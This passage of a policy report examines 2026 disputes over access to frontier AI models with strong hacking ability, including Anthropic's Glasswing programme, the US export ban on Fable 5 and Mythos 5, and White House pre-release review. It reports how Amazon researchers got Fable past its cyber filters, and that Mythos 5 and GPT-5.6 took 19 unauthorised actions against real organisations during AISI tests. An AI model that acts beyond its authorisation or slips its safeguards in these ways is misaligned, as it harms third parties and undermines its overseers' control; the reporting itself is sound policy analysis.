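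OpenAI's approach works only if the safeguards on the public version hold. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. But GPT-5.5 was not far behind Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) noted that AISI first reported GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in two attempts out of ten. AISI later raised this to three. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe, which is some evidence for OpenAI's approach, at least for a model at that level. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was much better at exploiting flaws, so the same safeguards might not have been enough for it.

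British banks had more success getting access from OpenAI. By early June it had given nine of them access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, according to FinTech Global's *OpenAI expands GPT-5.5 Cyber rollout to major UK banks* (2026). George Osborne, a former chancellor who now works for OpenAI, said that such tools "need to be in the hands of the right people", Retail Banker International reported. OpenAI has to decide who those people are, so at its top level of access it was doing a version of what it had criticised in April.

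### What Britain and Anthropic gained

Early access let the British government check Anthropic's alarming claim itself, and ministers had the result within about a week of the announcement. Few other governments could do this. The Decoder reported that Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model. The European Union's cybersecurity agency did not start testing the successor model, Mythos 5, until September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Even in Washington, Anthropic and OpenAI were still working in late April to get their models to federal agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*.

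It is harder to identify anything Britain did with the result that it could not have done without it. The American and Canadian authorities held emergency meetings with no British evaluation to rely on, and the ministers' advice would have made sense whatever AISI had found. Testing the model also did not repair British systems, which is what the banks wanted it for. The most lasting benefit was probably to AISI, which learned that its tests had become too easy and began building harder ones with active defenders.

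AISI's tests gave Anthropic credible outside evidence of what Mythos could do. A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell can seem to be advertising it, and RUSI notes that some people saw the Mythos release as a publicity stunt. In May, Anthropic listed outside evidence for the model's abilities and put AISI's result first. The ministers had also named the company in a letter addressed to every business leader in the country. But Anthropic did not control what AISI published. The institute described the limits of its tests, and within weeks it reported that a competitor's model had performed almost as well.

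### Who got to defend themselves first

RUSI objects mainly to the lack of accountability in tiered access, rather than to the tiers themselves. It wants to know who sets them, by what published criteria, and what an excluded organisation can do about it. A British bank outside Glasswing had only Anthropic's general description of Glasswing's members to go on, and no independent body to appeal to. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, adds that such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and set a precedent that less scrupulous ones could exploit. By July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) expected that talk among the G7 countries of a "trusted partners" scheme would increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those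 without.

Anthropic replies that a wider release would have helped attackers too, and its own repair figures support this. By late May, 75 of the 530 reported flaws had been fixed, so anyone with the same model could have searched the same code and found hundreds of unfixed flaws. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

This is a good argument against selling Mythos Preview to the public in April, but a much weaker one against giving it to HSBC. Every extra user adds some risk of theft or misuse, but a vetted British bank adds hardly more than an American one. The case for restriction also weakens with time, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. A defender left off the list for half a year could lose most of the head start that Glasswing was supposed to provide.

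Anthropic said in June that it intended to expand the programme much further abroad. Ten days later, the US government banned exports of the successor models, and the company could no longer decide alone which countries would get them.

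## The June 2026 US export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the successor models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described how its filters redirected questions on subjects such as hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Project Glasswing partners could use it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from both models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone, including Americans, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

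### The order of 12 June

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic expected people to find narrower tricks and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate them.

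Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify software flaws despite the filters. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to senior officials. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little reason to exaggerate. The Stimson Center dates the warning to 12 June, which would mean officials ordered the worldwide ban on the day they were warned.

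*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's version of that day, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after it refused. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that an unnamed official also said Anthropic had turned down a request to pause. Anthropic's statement that night did not mention such a request, but complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

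Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last until he sent another letter changing it.

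### How serious the bypass was

Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, is the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report, and she sided with Anthropic. In her account, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Fable refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers needed several further manual steps to get anything more. She thought this should never have led to an export control.

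Anthropic published its own tests on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It disclosed that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. But all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. Anthropic explained that it sets its filters to block many harmless requests as a margin for error, so someone can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. It put Amazon's method in this category. Anthropic was testing its own product, though Amazon and the government had the same report and could check the results.

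Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a hole in Fable's filters might have given users access to the hacking skills that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell. The government's case therefore does not depend on Amazon's method being dangerous in itself. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends stopping access on that suspicion and settling the technical argument later. This makes sense if the pause is short and the evidence then gets a proper hearing. Thezvi ridiculed the order but also thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

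Anthropic replied that every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all of them would stop all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 security leaders, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the Commerce Department to drop the restrictions, arguing that the restrictions were hampering people who find and fix flaws.

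### How using a model became an export

Export controls usually apply to published categories of goods and technology. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can write privately to one company and require a licence for particular exports, with immediate effect. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The bureau has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

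Lutnick cited two powers:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela

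Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking ability gave the second ground some factual basis, but the law firm knew of no precedent for using that ground against all foreigners, whatever their country.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, showing a controlled manufacturing process to a foreign engineer in a Californian laboratory counts as an export to her own country, because she could take the knowledge home. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt, but many foreign staff at American AI companies are neither. Rozenshtein pointed out that the order might have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

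The rule suits an employee who handles a model's weights better than a customer who types in a question, because the customer receives only an answer while the weights and code stay on a server. The bureau concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and companies still rely on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked the power to control it.

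Commerce might answer this in two ways. One is to argue that a foreign laboratory could copy some of the technology by distillation, without seeing the weights. Distillation means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though a skilled person can work backwards from them to the source code. If that laborious route doesn't count as an export, distillation probably doesn't either.

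Rozenshtein's more promising suggestion is that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's order covered every answer, including help with a spreadsheet. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, so the legal argument would depend on the same dispute over the jailbreak.

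No court seems to have settled whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later, which removed most of the reason for the case. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they believed the 2018 act required. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

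### Why Americans lost the models too

Lutnick's letter left American citizens free to use both models, but Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens. Customers open accounts with an email address, and anyone can disguise their internet address with a commercial virtual private network. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that checking locations would not have helped, because the order also covered a foreign-born engineer in a San Francisco office. Many customers are companies whose software sends requests to Claude on behalf of staff or clients Anthropic never deals with. With criminal penalties possible and the order already in force, the only safe course was to switch both models off for everyone.

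That choice also helped Anthropic politically, because it gave American customers a reason to complain to Washington. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, raises the possibility that this was part of the purpose. It can't have been the main reason, because the practical obstacle was real. But Mythos 5 went to a few known organisations, and Anthropic could in principle have asked them to restrict it to Americans. It would then have had to rely on each organisation's checks, with penalties for any mistake.

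### What allies lost, and what they asked for

Ordinary British businesses lost less than the headlines suggested. The Next Web reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had their Fable tools disabled. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few can have depended on it, and they could still use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) is more concerned that repeated bans would make British firms that build products on American models fall behind their American rivals. In June those rivals lost the models too, at least for the first two weeks.

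Mythos 5 was harder to replace because it was the model meant for finding and repairing software flaws. According to Chatham House, the European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it days later. The order made no exception for allied governments' testers. AISI had just helped to test Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let AISI's non-American staff continue testing.

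Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said a decision taken in another country had cut off the most advanced AI "for everyone in Britain". The decision had also cut off everyone in America, which he did not mention. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, was milder, saying on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be wrong not to diversify their suppliers (Fortune, 2026).

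The same day, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). He accepted that the models raised serious security concerns but objected to Washington's response. The order gave a French hospital the same status as Chinese military intelligence, even though the regulation that Lutnick cited names particular countries. Chinese agents could pose as French customers of an online service open to anyone, but that is a poor reason to exclude the EU's own cybersecurity staff.

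Britain's response was less public. *UK Seeks Exemption from US Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Downing Street officials had contacted people across the US administration to seek an exemption. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (Awesome Capital, 2026), a New York Post report, quoted another official as saying that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical".

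Starmer's spokesman denied to Politico that Britain had requested access to the models, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026). Both accounts may be true if officials asked Washington informally and dropped the idea when they heard the answer. The denial also spared Starmer a public refusal in the week he met Trump.

The refusal is easier to understand if the problem was a flaw in Fable's filters, because the flaw would be present for British users too. American officials indicated that they would rather lift the restriction for everyone than for one country, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. They eventually lifted it for everyone.

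The G7 countries tried a joint approach at their summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. On the first evening, representatives of several members suggested to Lutnick a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models. The conversation took place on the sidelines of a dinner, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that the scheme was meant to let members strengthen their defences against rivals such as China.

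On 17 June President Macron said he expected progress on broadening access in the coming weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). Amodei joined the leaders for lunch that day, but RUSI says that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting reached no firm conclusion. No one had publicly settled who would choose the partners or what the partners would have to do in return.

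### The return, Americans first

Anthropic sent staff to Washington on 15 June to meet Commerce officials and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei kept in the background during the talks and that his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 without a licence. The G7 had used the same phrase, but Lutnick's partners were a list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes some sense, because a small group of known defenders is much easier to monitor than the general public.

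Four days later Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, Baran reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

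Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but interrupted more harmless programming work. It said CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported this accurately, the government's own testers thought the original safeguards were strong, which makes the worldwide ban harder to defend.

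The company promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, a significant amount of computing power, and an early look at its reports on hackers. It made no similar promises to AISI or any other allied institute in that announcement.

### Favouritism, security or caution

The simplest argument that the ban was meant to favour Americans is that the order named only foreigners. Americans lost the models too, but that counts against favouritism only if officials foresaw it, and they may have assumed that Anthropic could sort its users by nationality. Stronger evidence against favouritism is that officials, by their own account, first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, and a withdrawal would have taken it from Americans as well. The ban also undercut the administration's own campaign to get other countries to use American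 AI, as Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*.

The partial return on 26 June is harder to explain without some preference for Americans. Glasswing already had vetted members abroad, but Commerce approved only American organisations. It allowed their foreign staff access too, so a British engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 while her counterpart at a British bank could not. Commerce can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a British one, which might justify starting with American companies, but officials do not seem to have given this reason. The gap lasted only four days under the export rules, so it could also have come only from the order in which Commerce handled approvals.

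Security concerns explain the original order better. There was a specific report about a model with strong hacking skills, and the restriction ended once the two sides had agreed on safeguards. At the start, an official told Axios that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. The ban lasted 18 days. But a careful security screen would have made room for AISI and included a check of whether competitors' models could do the same thing. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

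The ban raised the suspicion that Washington was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the ban on social media. But a week after the order, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Anthropic was also not the only company under pressure. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, though at the administration's request rather than under an order. The Pentagon dispute may have made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances, but there is little sign that it caused the ban.

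Anthropic objected to the order that shut foreigners out and lobbied against it, so the company's own caution played almost no part in the ban. Caution may have helped keep foreigners out afterwards. From 30 June Anthropic needed no licence to give Mythos 5 to its foreign Glasswing partners, yet it announced that day that it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to them. Commerce had just shown that it could cut off both models in an evening, and it had kept the power to do so again.

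## The US government's claim to see new models first

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export ban, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI companies to show the government their most capable models before giving them to outside partners. Companies could refuse, and the order ruled out any licensing system. By the end of June, OpenAI had cut back a launch at officials' request.

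### The end of the hands-off policy

Trump began his second term by rejecting this kind of oversight. On his first day he revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had asked developers to run safety evaluations and report on models with possible military uses, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that success would come from building. The administration also dropped a Biden rule requiring licences for advanced chips around the world and tried to block state AI safety laws, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

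Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed officials' minds. By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models and had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not have the power to block them. People at the companies told Axios they were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures and partly to get the new tools to defenders sooner.

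The White House was already objecting to particular plans, including Anthropic's proposal to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it cited national security but also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second concern was about the government's priority among Anthropic's users, and would have applied to a harmless model too.

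### CAISI's agreements and its silence

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under Biden. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, as they do for AISI in Britain. Evaluators from across the US government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

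CAISI had also been publishing some of its findings. In the week after the June order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing them while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. CAISI was to keep testing and share its results inside the government.

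A rivalry lay behind this. The Journal called the order a victory for Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, while some officials complained that it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. The halt removed one of the few ways for outsiders, including foreign governments, to check whether Washington's worries about a model had any basis.

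### What the June order asks for

The White House had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May, and had already invited AI executives, when it abruptly postponed the event, Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The main change was a shorter government review. The signed order allows up to 30 days. The May draft allowed up to 90, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm.

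The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires agencies to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

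The 30 days come before the model goes to those partners, so the partners' early access adds to the public's wait. GPT-5.6 later spent 13 days with selected partners. A company that gave the government its full 30 days and its partners another 13 would hold a finished model back from the public for about six weeks.

The order does not mention allied governments, but it directs officials to help American agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to covered models where appropriate. The order does not define "trusted partner", so AISI might count as one, but the American review would still come first. In September the White House asked companies to follow that sequence.

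There is a good reason to keep the threshold secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that detailed tests of hacking ability could show criminals how to assess and improve their own systems. But the secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether officials treat two similar models alike. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under powers set out in published law.

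### The GPT-5.6 request

Later in June the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), led by Cairncross, and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" ability. Lutnick discussed it with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

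OpenAI complied on 26 June, but Altman called the change "bad news" on social media. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it denies the best tools to people who need them, including security defenders and partners abroad. The company said it had accepted the limit because it thought this offered the best chance of a wider release within weeks. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI opened the model to the public the next day.

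OpenAI gave way two weeks after the export ban on Anthropic's models, and the threat of a similar ban may have influenced it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, treats the ban as an implicit threat to every developer. The threat probably mattered more to OpenAI's decision to keep out its own customers, which it didn't like, than to its decision to show the government its model. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the ban, so it was probably willing to show them the model anyway.

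The State Department defended the restriction. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, asked it whether moves like this contradicted its efforts to build coalitions around American AI. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes a representative's answer that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". That is a fair point, but allies might still want to know how long the protection will last and whom it protects the technology from.

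### Who approves the partner lists

On 17 July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could have the newest models. It cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said future launches through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, would need explicit government approval for each partner. CNBC was also told that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched that week, would put officials in charge of approving access.

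A White House official denied that the government approves model releases, telling CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The denial does not rule out a government role in choosing partners, which is different from approving a release. The June order itself provides for companies to choose partners in collaboration with the government. OpenAI had said only that it "shared" its partners' participation with officials, which could mean anything from sending a list to waiting for permission. However, CNBC's sources were anonymous and were partly describing plans. The White House (2026) announcement of Gold Eagle covers receiving reports of flaws, checking them and speeding up repairs, but does not mention approving companies' customers.

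It seems safe to say that companies were now clearing their lists with officials and would think hard before including a partner to whom officials objected. Formal approval may add little to the influence officials already have. For a British bank hoping to join Glasswing, persuading Anthropic may no longer be enough, and neither the bank nor Anthropic can point to a published test that the bank has passed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the trusted partner programme might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

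### The August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 4 August they went through the resulting framework at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and said they would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

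Outsiders know about the meeting only from people who attended or heard about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies would submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This is better than testing early versions, because the Mythos Preview that AISI first tested was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners had received. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees would face limits on using it.

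By these accounts, the framework excludes open-weight models. On security grounds this is backwards, because nobody can recall an open model, so only a review before release could prevent harm. The exclusion makes more sense given the limits of Washington's reach, since the open models that worry it most come from Chinese firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be very unlikely to submit them voluntarily to the NSA.

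American makers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. It spares them a delay, but customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Smaller firms also had little say. Campus Technology, citing Politico, notes that only a handful of companies took part in the discussions and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had earlier sent joint comments on a draft. The three companies asked to keep running comparison tests during development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

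Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration the day before the meeting. They asked who would classify a model as a risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

### How a voluntary request binds a company

The order does not penalize a company that refuses. The pressure to agree comes from other actions the government can take against the company and from what the company hopes to gain.

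**Export orders** are the most frightening of these. In June, a single letter from Commerce took two models away from every customer on the day it arrived. Bloomberg's analysis in Insurance Journal (2026) saw a precedent for OpenAI, Google and Meta, and argued that the administration had created a licensing regime despite saying in its own order that it wouldn't. Commerce's legal case may have been weak, as Anthropic's customers and several lawyers thought, but a company could still lose months of sales before winning in court.

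**Defence contracts** matter less financially. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, a small sum for a company that investors valued at more than $900 billion a year later. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the two fell out when Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance in the United States, and the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

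At the time, Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified networks, according to The Lion's *Trump admin reportedly softening stance after row with AI giant*. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. The Pentagon later made deals with seven technology companies, which International Business Times UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment* presented as a snub to Anthropic. A company that refuses the government's terms can therefore expect a rival to replace it quickly.

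**The "supply chain risk" label** reaches further because it affects what other businesses buy. The government normally reserves it for firms tied to foreign adversaries. In March the Pentagon applied it to Anthropic under two laws. This barred contractors from using Claude on the defence work it covered. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received one key document, dated 3 March, on 19 March.

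Courts have reached opposite results under the two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and in August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had misused it. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the other law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under that law by two votes to one. The majority thought that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and saw no link between the label and Anthropic's public criticism.

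The government's argument has some force, because a commander can't easily plan around a tool whose maker may object to how it is used, and the United States was at war with Iran. But the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Meanwhile, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could apply to any American supplier whose usage limits conflict with what the government says it needs.

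The label can also affect British companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises firms inside and outside the United States to check whether they use Anthropic's models in work for the US government, even as subcontractors. The label is weaker as a threat because officials want the best models too. Within two months of imposing it, the White House was working on guidance to let agencies bypass the label and use Anthropic's newer systems.

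**Planned stock-market listings** increase the financial risk of these restrictions for AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for public listings in 2026, and people buying shares would want to know whether Washington could stop a product from going on sale. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish", meaning that he expected them to lower what investors would pay. A listing also gives a company some reason to resist the government, since shareholders dislike delayed launches, but a two-week delay that the company agreed to is much easier to explain to them than an unexpected ban.

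**Trusted supplier status** is a reward for companies that let the government see their models early. RUSI points out that early access gives the government a reason to buy from these companies, and that trusted status may be worth more to a company than staying independent of such arrangements. Campus Technology adds that officials can also offer or withhold research funding and access to critical infrastructure programmes. Outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration weighed in a given decision, but all of them favour agreeing, and a foreign government has little to counter them with.

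### Microsoft's promise to go to court

Microsoft, by contrast, published a set of commitments to European customers after Trump's tariffs of April 2025, including a promise to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend or cease its cloud services in Europe. It made the promise before any such order existed, when customers could still consider it in choosing a supplier.

Microsoft's promise to sue would have done little for British users in 2026. It covers cloud operations and formal orders, so a quiet request to delay a model, or to leave a foreign bank off a list, gives Microsoft nothing to sue over. A lawsuit also doesn't suspend an order by itself, so Microsoft would have to obey in the meantime or risk penalties. Microsoft has not had to keep the promise, and it too signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May.

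Still, a company that has publicly promised to resist damages its reputation if it gives in without a fight. Anthropic has shown that an AI developer can sue the administration and keep working with it, though its suit was about the label, not access for foreigners. An equivalent promise for AI models would need to cover requests as well as orders, perhaps by committing the company to tell affected customers that a government had asked it to exclude them.

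### The case for reviewing at home first

The first argument for giving the US early access to new models is that it allows time to fix security flaws. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the order (2026) describes models that can find unknown flaws by themselves, write working exploits and carry out complex attacks with little human help. Each new model of this kind may expose flaws that earlier ones missed. If the government and its partners get it first, they can search the most important American systems and fix what they find before an attacker has the same tool. Gold Eagle exists partly to keep organisations from duplicating scans of the same code and to decide which repairs matter most.

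Giving even a friendly foreign government access during those weeks is a complication, because its testers might learn of a weakness in a system the US military uses before the military has repaired it. The companies are also American, so the US government has to answer to voters if a model causes a disaster.

This supports a short review, especially for models that really are much better at hacking, but it is a weaker reason to make AISI wait. Giving AISI access adds a small number of vetted people, and the institute has tested such models since 2024, mostly against its own simulated networks. However, Nolan reports that in July 2026 Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cyber evaluations, after the institute had given them internet access and turned off key safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that summer that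 their models had breached other companies' systems during testing, so the AISI incidents are a reason for stricter test conditions everywhere.

Thirty days may also be too short to achieve the purpose. In late May, most of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unfixed. Many of those programs run in both Britain and America, and delaying foreign defenders slows repairs for both countries.

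### Sacks and the race with China

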